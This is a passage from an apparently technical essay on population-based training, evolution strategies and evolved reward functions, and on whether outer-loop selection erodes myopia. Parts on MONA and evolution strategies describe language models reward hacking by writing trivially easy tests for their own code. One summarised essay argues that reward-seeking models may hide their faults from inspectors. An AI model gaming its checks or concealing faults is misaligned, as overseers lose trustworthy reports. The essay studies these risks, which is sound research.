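With swapping, cooperating only lowers a learner's own reward, and the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Under PBT that learner is a competitor, so cooperating hurts the cooperator's rank both by lowering its own reward and by raising a competitor's. Swapping brought behaviour in both unit tests close to that of learners without an outer loop, and in the Q-learning control no learner cooperated more than half the time.

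The one exception was with 10 learners and an interval of one, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues call such exceptions interesting but do not explain them. A likely reason is that copying soon fills a small population with related learners. If the rotation moves every learner along by one place, each learner always follows the same neighbour, and once that neighbour is a copy of it, $q$ and $p$ rise and fall together again.

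In the recommender simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under PBT, although there were twice as many learners as steps in the interval. Without PBT, swapping mainly made learning worse. The copies of the prisoner's dilemma always follow the same rules, so a policy that suits one suits them all, but the recommenders' audiences grow apart, so a network that has adapted to one audience is then given quite different readers. Krueger and colleagues had not expected the technique to suit this environment, but the environment resembles the intended application more closely than the dilemma does.

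### Short-sighted and far-sighted at once

These results are compatible with the greediness of PBT, despite the apparent conflict, because the benefit of cooperating comes so soon. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next step's reward by 1, whereas a high learning rate may take many thousands of steps to improve performance.

We can see both effects by changing the dilemma so that the benefit of cooperation arrives after 50 steps instead of one. Suppose that everyone has been defecting and one learner switches to constant cooperation. With an interval of 100 steps, the cooperator has begun to benefit by the time PBT first scores it, and it ranks first. With an interval of 10, it ranks last in the first round and copies a defector. In the original dilemma, the benefit arrives so soon that a longer interval does little to help selection take it into account, and mostly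 gives gradient descent more time to undo selection's effects.

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit of training, such as one game or one conversation, and developers often assume that training rewards nothing beyond it. The incentivized episode is the span of consequences that training actually pressures the model to care about, and it may be longer. In the dilemma, the intuitive episode is one step, and adding PBT extends the incentivized episode without changing the reward.

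Carlsmith's own example is a population of 1,000 agents that each play 100 games, after which the trainers keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice early games for a better final one would have an advantage, even if the update after each game depended only on that game. But he adds that an outer loop may put much weaker pressure on agents than gradient descent does.

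The experiments show that PBT can reveal an incentive hidden from gradient descent, but they don't show how often this happens when the networks are large and the rewarded behaviour is hard to find. The learners in the unit tests had one or two adjustable numbers, and the recommender had a single hidden layer of 100 units. The random starting policies also included plenty of cooperators for PBT to copy, whereas some learner would have to find a complicated way of manipulating an audience by chance before PBT could copy it.

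### Work on outer loops and myopia since 2020

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has published code for replicating parts of the dilemma experiment, but most later work bears on the question only indirectly. When Xu and colleagues applied PBT to language models, populations of eight models, each with 4 or 9 billion parameters, outperformed eight independent runs on puzzles, mathematics, and tasks in simulated apps, using the same computing time. But they ranked the models on fixed validation problems. A model's answers could not make later problems easier, so the ranking created no incentive to change future inputs, unlike in the recommender simulation.

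An outer loop can also change behaviour for reasons other than selection for later rewards. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), eight learners with the same fixed settings trained on a series of tasks, and the worst periodically copied the weights of the best. The population often kept more of its earlier skills than a single learner trained with the same total number of updates. Tests ruled out several explanations, including the diversity of the population. But the eight learners shared the updates, so each network had only about an eighth as many updates that could overwrite its earlier skills, and that alone might explain much of the benefit. Comparing training with and without PBT doesn't isolate foresight unless the experimenters also control for differences like this one.

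Whether myopia survives an outer loop matters more now that researchers propose it as a safety measure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained a language model that first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. Under their method, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later:

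$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A.$$

Reward for passing the tests therefore never reinforces the earlier choice of easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has one. They also found that the cheating can return if the overseer's approval depends on what happened afterwards.

PBT could reintroduce selection for outcomes. Suppose developers trained a population with this method but ranked its members by how often each model's finished code passed the tests that model had written. A model that happened to write easy tests would score higher, and PBT would copy it, although no gradient update had rewarded it for writing them. This is an inference from the unit tests rather than an experimental result, and developers could avoid the problem by ranking the models on independent tests.

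People can also act as an outer loop when they inspect a trained model, reject it, and train another. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, an essay on models that seek reward for its own sake, argues that a model which cares about reward beyond the present episode has a reason to hide its faults from inspectors, and so might survive their selection more often. Where episodes affect one another, training may instead favour models that care only about the present episode, because helping a later episode then reduces reward in the present one. Current training mostly keeps episodes separate, but the essay predicts that this will change as several models learn together on shared projects. Based on judgement rather than experiment, it gives a tentative 55% chance that reward-seeking models of the near future will care only about the present episode.

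Running the unit test on a finished language model would not settle the question either. In *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, one of the original authors explains that the test evaluates learning algorithms, not models. In the original experiments, the reward shaped the learner through training. A finished model would have to get its goal another way, such as from a written instruction, and it might cooperate just because it was imitating far-sighted people in its training text. One suggestion in the discussion was to pose the dilemma in an invented language, different enough from that text to make simple imitation unlikely.

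## Evolution strategies: selection on the weights themselves

In PBT, selection and gradient descent are separate processes and can push a network in different directions. An evolution strategy has only one process, which perturbs the weights themselves and moves them towards the variants that scored well. This form of selection amounts to gradient ascent on a smoothed version of the score.

### The method and what it climbs

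The first evolution strategies, in the 1960s, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the version behind most recent work. It starts each round from a single set of weights, $\theta$, and draws $n$ random perturbations $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$. Each is a list of numbers, one per weight, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then scores the variants $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbations, and updates the weights using the scores $F_i$:

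$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A variant that scored 10 shifts the weights along its perturbation ten times as strongly as one that scored 1. The program then discards all the variants and draws new ones.

To see what this update climbs, consider the average score of all possible variants of $\theta$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathrm{E}\big[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\big] = \int F(x)\,p_\theta(x)\,dx,$$

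where $p_\theta$ is the bell-shaped density of variants around $\theta$. Moving $\theta$ changes only the density, and the derivative of the density is $p_\theta(x)\,(x-\theta)/\sigma^2$. Since $x - \theta = \sigma\epsilon$,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{E}\big[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big].$$

The update estimates this expectation by averaging over $n$ samples. It uses only the values of $F$, so $F$ doesn't need a usable gradient. Because the perturbations have mean zero, the expectation on the right is the covariance between score and perturbation, which is the selection term in Price's equation. Selection is therefore the same step as gradient ascent on $J$, the average score of the perturbed networks, rather than on $F$, the score of the single network at their centre.

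The method is easy to run on many machines. If each worker has the others' random seeds, it can reconstruct their perturbations, so workers only need to exchange scores. With 1,440 processor cores, Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine. On 51 Atari games, evolution strategies scored higher than a standard reinforcement-learning method on 23 and lower on 28.

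### A narrow peak and a broad hill

The difference between $J$ and $F$ can decide where training ends. Take a network with one weight and a score with two bell-shaped bumps: a peak of height 1 and width 0.1, and a hill of height 0.8 and width 1. Averaging a bump of height $h$ and width $w$ over perturbations of size $\sigma$ gives a wider bump of height

$$\frac{h\,w}{\sqrt{w^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the peak shrinks to about 0.20 and the hill only to about 0.72. The best single network is on the peak, but most of its variants are outside it.

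The method may even leave a peak it has already found. Suppose the peak is 2 units from the top of the hill. A network exactly on the peak scores about 1.11, because the hill adds a little there. But the smoothed score rises all the way from there to near the top of the hill, so the evolution strategy moves off the peak and settles near the hilltop, with a score of 0.8. With perturbations smaller than about 0.076, the peak would have the higher average. The effect is stronger with more weights, because each weight multiplies the averages by another factor of the same kind. With ten weights and $\sigma = 0.5$, the hill averages 0.26 and the peak less than one ten-millionth.

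Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, ran the method on similar toy landscapes with two weights. One was a broad hill with a small patch of zero reward at its centre. With large perturbations, the method centred its variants on the patch, so the central network scored nothing while most of the variants scored well. Another landscape had a strip of zero reward across the route to higher scores. With large perturbations, some variants landed beyond the strip, and the method crossed it. When nothing good lay on the far side, it stayed where it was. Ordinary gradient-following with momentum, which keeps moving in directions that recently helped, also crossed the strip to reach higher scores, but it moved into the empty region even when nothing good lay beyond.

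Those experiments compare evolution strategies with finite differences, which estimate a slope by making tiny changes to the weights. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) objects that the two estimates become identical as the population grows. The proof is sound, but in it both methods use perturbations of the same size, so both follow the smoothed score. Lehman and colleagues agree that an evolution strategy with tiny perturbations behaves like ordinary finite differences.

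### Do evolved walkers tolerate changes to their weights?

Lehman and colleagues then tested for the effect in a real network, a humanoid controller with about 167,000 weights. They trained ten controllers by each of three methods: an evolution strategy, gradient-based reinforcement learning, and a genetic algorithm, which mutates whole networks and keeps the best 5%. All the controllers averaged about 6,000 points, enough for a competent walk. The researchers generated 1,000 variants of each controller with $\sigma = 0.02$, scored every variant over 100 trials, and divided the median variant's score by the original's.

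By this measure, the controllers trained with evolution strategies tolerated the changes significantly better than the other two groups (p < 0.01). The genetic algorithm had trained with perturbations about a ninth as large, because larger ones made its training unstable. Lehman and colleagues found that its controllers lost more of their performance even under those smaller perturbations than the evolution strategies controllers did under the larger ones. So mutation and selection don't produce this robustness by themselves, at least at these settings. PBT also copies whole networks, and its scores come from unperturbed weights, so we have no similar reason to expect it to favour robustness.

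The test used perturbations of the same size as those the evolution strategy had trained with, so it confirms that training raised $J$. It does not show that the controllers would cope with a slippery floor or a push, which Lehman and colleagues leave open. A network could also pass by having larger weights, since a perturbation of fixed size then has less effect. Salimans and colleagues shrink the weights slightly at each step to prevent this, but the test doesn't measure perturbations relative to the size of each network's weights.

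### A goal or a bias

Nobody set out to produce robust walkers. Lehman and colleagues took the value 0.02 from earlier experiments by Salimans and colleagues, who had chosen it for performance. This leaves open whether robustness is a goal of the method or only a side effect.

For small perturbations, a standard expansion separates the two parts of what the method climbs:

$$J(\theta) \approx F(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta F(\theta).$$

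$\Delta F$, the sum of second derivatives, is negative at the top of a peak, and more negative for sharper peaks. The second term therefore penalizes sharpness, with weight $\sigma^2/2$.

Robustness could be called a goal because the method trades it against the score at a definite rate. If we make the hill narrower or the peak broader, the preferred location changes accordingly. This is the kind of adaptation to changed consequences that Kenton and colleagues look for in an agent. A fixed tendency, such as starting from small weights, would not respond this way.

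Calling the sharpness penalty a bias is also reasonable. In statistics, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the quantity someone wants to know. A developer who wants the highest $F$ needs to know the slope of $F$, and the sharpness penalty makes the average estimate differ from that slope.

The choice between the two is easier if the method can also adjust $\sigma$. A cloud's average score can't exceed its best score, so $J$ is highest when the cloud shrinks to a single point at the peak. Some evolution strategies do adjust the spread, and in those the pressure for robustness can disappear. The version of Salimans and colleagues keeps that pressure only because the developers hold $\sigma$ fixed. In the modest sense of "goal" that fits PBT, the method's goal is a high average score under perturbations of a given size, and robustness is a means to that.

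Some developers do intend this result. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), on language models, defines its objective from the start as the average reward of the perturbed models. *ESSAM* (2026) combines an evolution strategy with a second technique designed to find flat regions.

### Thirty variants for billions of weights

Until recently, researchers used evolution strategies on networks with at most a few million weights, often with populations in the thousands. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied them to all the weights of seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each, using only 30 variants per update. They replaced each variant's raw score with how far it was above or below the population's average, in standard deviations.

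The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised the score of the largest Qwen model, which has 7 billion weights, from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement-learning method reached 55.1%. Across the seven models, the average gain was 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO, a widely used method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones.

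Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the smaller models and found GRPO ahead on both. The table gives Countdown accuracy in per cent, with the better of two GRPO configurations for Qiu and colleagues:

| Model | Evolution strategy, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategy, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
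|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

On Llama, the two studies report similar results for the evolution strategy but different results for GRPO, so much of the advantage reported in 2025 may come from a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues describe the two methods as within 3 to 4 points of each other. This is true of most of their eight comparisons, but the gap is 22.4 points for Llama on Countdown.

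*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which allows much larger populations by building each perturbation of a weight matrix from two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the thinnest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Sarkar and colleagues used populations of up to 1,048,576 to train a small language model from scratch. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a model trained by gradient descent, though the two models had different designs. They call EGGROLL competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, show that EGGROLL's average update is a transformed gradient of the smoothed score, so thin perturbations don't remove the smoothing. Their own variant, which scores each perturbation once instead of twice, did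 better in eleven of fourteen settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights.

Studies also disagree about how small a population can be. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trace much of the conflict to how researchers define and rescale the reward. With two variants, for example, rescaling by standard deviations turns any difference in reward, however small, into +1 and −1. If both variants answer the same number of questions correctly, there is nothing to learn from.

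### Learning from variants that are all worse

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. Partway through training, practically every variant scored worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving. Even before this result, thirty random directions among billions seemed far too few to find an improvement.

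Suppose, for example, with invented numbers, that a perturbation's movement along the slope typically raises or lowers the score by 1 point, while the curvature of the landscape lowers every variant's score by about 10. The effect of curvature is almost equal for all variants because random perturbations in billions of dimensions have almost the same length. The 30 variants then score around 10 points below the parent, and the best of them about 8 below.

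Copying the best variant would greatly lower the score. But the differences between the variants still show the direction of the slope, and the irrelevant movements largely cancel in the weighted average. With the step size of Qiu and colleagues, half the perturbation size, the update gains 0.5 points from the slope. Its irrelevant part is much shorter than a single perturbation, so the curvature subtracts only $0.25 \times 10/30$, or about 0.08 points. The parent improves by about 0.42 points.

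Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the weights toward the best of the 30 variants, with the step scaled down to the length of a normal update. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average. Although smaller perturbations produced more variants that beat the parent, the model learned more slowly because small random jumps in the score hid the differences between variants.

In these results, perturbations hardly changed the original model's average score, but the same perturbations greatly lowered the score after 500 updates. The original had fewer correct answers to lose, and there was no gradient-trained model for comparison. Even so, climbing the smoothed score doesn't guarantee a network that tolerates perturbation, because $F$ can rise faster than the sharpness penalty grows.

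They are also relevant to a theorem by Sarkar and colleagues. If $\sigma$ shrinks fast enough as the number of weights grows, the update approaches the ordinary gradient, and any preference for robustness disappears. But on a straight slope, about half the variants would beat the parent. Almost none did at the settings Qiu and colleagues used, so curvature clearly mattered there.

### Reward hacking

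Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, or scoring well in unintended ways. They rewarded Qwen2.5 7B for answers close in length to a short correct answer, without checking the content. When trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols unless it was also penalized for departing from the original model. When trained with an evolution strategy and no such penalty, it scored about as well and showed no hacking in four runs at each of two settings.

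They suggest that a hacked solution is usually surrounded by poor variants, so the average score around it is low. In the toy landscape, the hack would be the narrow peak. But smoothing only favors broad peaks over narrow ones, and an unintended solution can be a broad peak. A model that has learned to write trivially easy tests for its own code, as in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, might well keep doing so after small changes to its weights. An evolution strategy would then not select against the habit.

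Qiu and colleagues also mention sampling as a possible explanation. GRPO draws each word or symbol at random, so it can produce a nonsense symbol by chance and reinforce it, whereas the perturbed models always gave their most likely answer. We can't tell which explanation is right from one model and one very simple reward.

### Forgetting

Abdi and colleagues found that an evolution strategy can make a model worse at a task it isn't being trained on. While training Qwen2.5 1.5B on Countdown, they also tested it on HellaSwag, a set of common-sense questions about how a passage continues. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The evolution strategy also moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did and changed nearly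 all of them, whereas GRPO left about 95% almost untouched.

Most of that movement has nothing to do with the task. For a model with 7 billion weights and 30 variants, Dailey and colleagues calculate that each unit of useful movement comes with about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions. If the useful direction stayed the same for 500 updates, the ratio would fall to about 700, because useful movement adds up over updates while irrelevant movement partly cancels out. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that such drift makes direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" for language models, and searches a smaller set of directions instead.

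It is less clear whether the drift causes the forgetting. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also found that evolution strategies move the weights much further than GRPO for similar accuracy, but the effects on other abilities varied from one test to another. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes from these studies that nobody has shown that distance predicts forgetting in general, let alone causes it. That seems fair, since Abdi and colleagues measured only one older ability and did not vary the drift separately from the rest of the method.

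### No lasting lineages

Unlike a PBT worker, a variant in an evolution strategy exists for only one evaluation and has no descendants. It affects later rounds only through its contribution to one update of the shared weights, so no lineages compete over many rounds.

Frans and Witkowski (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, call evolution strategies greedy for this reason. In one of their simulations, each individual had a score and a second number that set how much its offspring's scores varied but didn't affect its own. When many lineages could survive side by side, the second number rose steadily, because lineages with more variable offspring produced more of the later winners. When only the best individual survived each round, the number showed no trend. This single-parent system is only a stand-in for an evolution strategy, because it picks a winner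 instead of averaging. The simulation's conditions also favored large mutations, which were as likely to help as to harm. In the harsher environments that Clune and colleagues simulated, mutation rates evolved too low even with many lineages.

The lack of lineages also changes which hidden incentives the method can respond to. Suppose an evolution strategy plays Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, scoring its variants one after another in the same environment for one step each. When a variant cooperates, the next variant gets the benefit, but its perturbation is independent, so the update favours defection. PBT, by contrast, could sustain cooperation even with an interval of one step.

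But if each evaluation lasts ten steps, a cooperating variant collects most of that benefit itself, and the update favours cooperation. Salimans and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method uses the total reward of an episode, with no discount for delay. To make an evolution strategy ignore late consequences, developers would have to end each evaluation before those consequences arrived.

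## Training runs in which selection set the learners' own rewards

In most of the runs described so far, people wrote the reward or loss that gradient descent optimized, and the outer loop only tuned how each network learned from it. Some researchers have also let the outer loop change the reward or loss, so selection helps determine what gradient descent trains each network to do.

### Capture the Flag

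DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents are the best-known example. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues described them in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), which *Science* published in 2019. They trained the agents on a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base. A player can tag an opponent, who then drops any flag and returns to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The map changes from game to game, and the agents receive only the screen image and the game's points.

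DeepMind wanted agents that win, but winning is a poor reward to learn from. An agent takes 4,500 actions in a game and would get one number at the end, with no hint of which actions mattered. An agent that trained on that number alone, by playing against itself, learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own table of internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the opponents' flag, tagging an opponent, or letting the opponents capture a flag. This gives two quantities to improve:

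$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathrm{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}(\rho_t)\Big], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = \mathrm{P}(\text{the agent's team wins}).$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the event at step $t$, $\mathbf{w}(\rho_t)$ is the agent's reward for it, and the discount factor $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later rewards count for less. Gradient descent raises $J_{\text{inner}}$ by changing the network's weights while the rewards stay fixed, and PBT raises $J_{\text{outer}}$ by changing the rewards, along with the learning rate and several other settings.

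An agent can't survive selection in this scheme just by having large rewards. In an invented example, agent A gets 3 points for picking up a flag and 1 for capturing it, and agent B gets 1 and 3. In a typical game A picks up 15 flags and captures 3, for 48 points, while B picks up 8 and captures 6, for 26. A collects nearly twice as much reward, but B wins most of the games, so the scheme replaces A with a copy of B, including B's rewards.

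The 30 agents in the population played with and against one another, each playing about 450,000 games. From time to time the program compared two agents' Elo ratings, which are used in chess to estimate the probability of winning from past results. If one agent's estimated chance of beating the other passed a threshold of 70%, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, rewards and settings. Each copied reward then had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%, and the agent trained for at least 1,000 games before its settings could change again.

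In a tournament with 40 human players, pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. Two professional games testers practised against the agents for twelve hours but won only 25% of games on unfamiliar maps. On one fixed map, they learned to win consistently by working out the routes the agents usually took and avoiding them. The agents reacted faster than people, but this doesn't fully explain their advantage. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) reported in *Capture the Flag* that strong human players won only 21% of games against agents that saw the game with a delay of 267 milliseconds.

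### What the evolved rewards contributed

The victories over humans depended on the whole system, including a network with both fast and slow memory. To isolate the effect of the rewards, we can compare two kinds of agent that had the same simpler network and both trained under PBT. One kind learned from Quake's standard points, which give 6 for capturing a flag and 1 for picking one up, and the other learned from evolved rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues tested pairs of each kind in a version of the game without opponents, on which neither had trained. The pairs with standard points averaged 14 flags a match, and those with evolved rewards averaged 23.

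That is a large difference, but selection may not account for all of it. Quake's standard scoring assigns no points to seven of the 13 events, including being tagged and losing a flag to the opponents. The evolved rewards started with a value for every event, and the researchers had decided which events were good and which were bad. Some of the gain could come from this longer list. Another group of agents that kept the researchers' starting rewards throughout would have separated the effect of the list from the effect of selection.

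Selection also couldn't reverse the researchers' judgement about which events were good, because multiplying a reward by 0.8 or 1.2 never changes its sign. If being tagged were sometimes useful, say because it sends a player home in time to defend the base, selection could have reduced the penalty but not turned it into a reward.

The rewards changed in ways that seem sensible. Early in training, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag, which a beginner can do long before it can carry the flag home. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled. Defence presumably matters more as the opponents improve, and late in training the agents also spent more time defending their base.

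However, chance could have produced changes of this size. An agent's lineage can contain at most about 450 rounds of copying, so each reward changes about 22 times on average at most. Four increases are enough to double it. If the rewards had no effect on who won, a given reward would still have about one chance in nine of at least doubling by the end, and one or two of the 13 would typically do so. (This estimate assumes the maximum number of copies. With fewer, chance would move the rewards less.)

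The extra defending doesn't show why the penalty grew, either. Agents trained by gradient descent would learn to defend more under a larger penalty, whether it had grown because it helped them win or because a lucky agent happened to have it. If several independent populations evolved the same changes, that would be stronger evidence that the changes helped agents win.

### Robot hands

In *DexPBT*, Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) used PBT to adjust five rewards for simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands. In the hardest tasks, a robot must pick up a block and move it to a given position and orientation, then repeat this with new targets until it fails. The robot gets rewards for moving its hand towards the block, lifting it, and bringing it closer to the target, with bonuses when it has lifted the block and when it reaches the target.

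The fitness depends on how many targets the robot reaches in a row and how close the block must come to each one. The required distance starts at 7.5 centimetres, and the program tightens it to 1 centimetre as the robot improves. Before the distance reaches 1 centimetre, the fitness is the fraction of the tightening completed plus 0.01 for each success. At 1 centimetre, the fitness is 1 plus the number of successes. A robot with ten successes at 4.25 centimetres therefore scores 0.6, while one with three successes at 1 centimetre scores 4.

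When the task was to turn and place a block with one arm, none of eight independent runs without PBT reached the 1-centimetre standard. Eight learners trained with PBT did much better with the same amount of computation, and the best learner in a population of 32 achieved more than 42 successes in a row.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from evolving the rewards, because PBT also copied weights and tuned other settings. The published rewards of the best learner in one two-armed run suggest that it may not have been much:

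| Reward for | Start | End | Change relative to the target bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the hand towards the block | 50 | 74.8 | +13% |
| Lifting the block | 20 | 22.1 | −16% |
| Having lifted it (bonus) | 300 | 414.4 | +4% |
| Moving it towards the target | 200 | 263.5 | 0% |
| Reaching the target (bonus) | 1,000 | 1,322.7 | – |

All five rewards rose, but the training program rescales rewards, so their absolute size matters little. The last column, calculated from the published values, shows that their proportions hardly changed.

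The robots' penalty for moving their joints fast may have changed more in relative weight, although it was not among the five rewards that PBT adjusted. If it stayed fixed while most of those rewards rose by about a third, it ended up counting for about a quarter less relative to them. Petrenko and colleagues report that their robots move aggressively enough to damage real equipment. They don't connect this to the penalty, which may have been too weak from the start.

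PBT also adjusted the discount factor, and only the population of 32 found solutions with a higher one, which gives later rewards more weight. For some targets, that population's best learner put the block back on the table, turned it there and picked it up again. This is slower than turning the block in the hand, but the robot is less likely to drop it. So although selection responds only to near-term fitness, it can favour learners that give later rewards more weight, if the benefit shows up in their fitness soon enough.

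### Footballers with too many rewards

In the robot and Capture the Flag runs, it is hard to tell whether selection found better rewards or just better networks. A football experiment shows more directly how selection can fail to find good rewards. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained populations of 16 simulated players for two-a-side matches. Match results determined the players' fitness, but the players learned from rewards for scoring, running towards the ball and moving the ball towards the goal, and from a penalty for conceding. PBT set the size and discount factor of each reward and of the penalty.

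The intermediate rewards were necessary. Players that got rewards only for goals learned to score, but they moved slowly and couldn't get up after a fall. The researchers then added two rewards for teamwork, one for kicking the ball towards a teammate and one for spreading out over the pitch. Players with these rewards did worse overall than players without them, and the ball's average speed towards the goal was about 30% lower.

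PBT could have avoided most of the damage by shrinking the two new rewards towards zero, which would have nearly restored the original set, but it did not do so. Liu and colleagues suggest that 16 players may be too few for PBT to tune so many settings at once.

### Evolving the loss

*Regularized Evolutionary Population-Based Training* (Liang, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gave selection more freedom. Image classifiers usually learn from a loss that is lowest when the network is certain of the right answer. The researchers replaced this loss with a polynomial that had eight adjustable numbers. The outer loop adjusted these numbers, along with the learning-rate schedule and another setting, and ranked 40 networks by their accuracy on images held back from training.

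Selection had to fix even the sign of the loss, because a starting loss was as likely to teach the opposite of the right answers as the right answers themselves. The eight numbers started at random values between −10 and 10. Every term of the polynomial contains one of six of these numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, so reversing the signs of all six reverses the whole loss and produces an equally likely starting loss.

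The final losses did train the networks to give right answers. In a simplified version with two classes, though, many were lowest when the network gave the right answer a value of about 0.7 and rose again as it approached certainty, so gradient descent pushed the networks away from becoming too sure. Fitness depended only on how many answers were right, so a network that gave every right answer 0.7 would still have perfect accuracy. Liang and colleagues think this kept the networks from fitting the quirks of their training images. They also conclude the effect weakened later in training, though their text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which way the curve moved.

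They call adapting weights and losses together "deceptive" because settings that make a network learn quickly at first are often bad for fine-tuning it at the end. The same greedy selection for short-term gains led PBT to cut learning rates too early.

As one remedy, the method alternates every five rounds between keeping only the most accurate networks and favouring accurate networks that succeed and fail on different images from the rest. As another, it trains the networks partly on the predictions of the previous round's best network, which makes them less likely to overfit the images used for scoring.

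On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the method reached 92.79% accuracy, compared with 92.42% for ordinary training and 91.53% for a PBT run that tuned only the learning rate. In five other comparisons with ordinary training, the gains ranged from 0.07 to 0.27 percentage points. The method used 40 times as much computing as ordinary training, at least on CIFAR-10. We don't know how much the evolved losses contributed to the gains, because the researchers left separate tests of the components for later.

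| Run | Fitness that people wrote | Rewards or losses open to selection | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag, 30 agents | Winning matches | Sizes of 13 rewards for game events | 23 flags a match without opponents, against 14 with standard points |
| DexPBT, 8 to 32 learners | Precision, then successes in a row | Sizes of five rewards, and the discount factor | Much better than independent runs; in one published case the rewards' proportions hardly changed |
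| Humanoid football, 16 players | Match results | Size and discount factor of each reward | Two extra teamwork rewards made play worse |
| Evolutionary Population-Based Training, 40 networks | Accuracy on held-out images | Eight numbers that define the loss | Gains of 0.07 to 0.37 points over ordinary training |

### Choosing means to a fixed end

A person who wants to win at Capture the Flag might decide to practise picking up flags first. This is instrumental reasoning, in which a person adopts one aim because it serves another. The outer loop does something that looks similar, since the rewards change while the fitness they serve stays fixed. The researchers describe this as optimisation rather than reasoning, but it strengthens the case for calling the loop goal-directed.

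Rewards affect which learners are copied only by changing their fitness. The loss experiment is the best evidence that the loop adjusts its means to its end. About half of the starting losses pushed networks away from right answers, and ranking by accuracy was enough to remove them. If the researchers had ranked networks higher for making more mistakes, the same program would presumably have kept those losses instead, so it seems to pass Kenton and colleagues' test.

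Requiring the loop to understand why a reward helps also seems too strict. An angler who learns by trial and error which bait works, without knowing why fish take it, is still trying to catch fish.

But the angler at least believes that the bait matters, and the outer loop has no such belief. It copies a winning network's rewards along with everything else, so a useless reward can spread. An angler who suspected that the bait was irrelevant could fish with two kinds from the same boat, a comparison that PBT never makes on purpose.

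The football result shows a limitation of this process. A coach who saw that the passing rewards were distracting the players would drop them and keep everything else the players had learned. Under PBT, smaller passing rewards could spread only if a player happened to have them and also did well enough for other players to copy it. PBT also cannot create a new kind of reward. People wrote the 13 events in Capture the Flag, and selection could only change how much each one counted.

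The versions of PBT that use Bayesian optimisation come slightly closer to having such a belief. If the settings they tuned included rewards, their statistical model would estimate how much each reward helps, but not why. In the runs described here, the loop selects means by their results, which fits the modest sense of "goal-directed" but is far from reasoning about them.

### Fitness, reward and what the learner pursues

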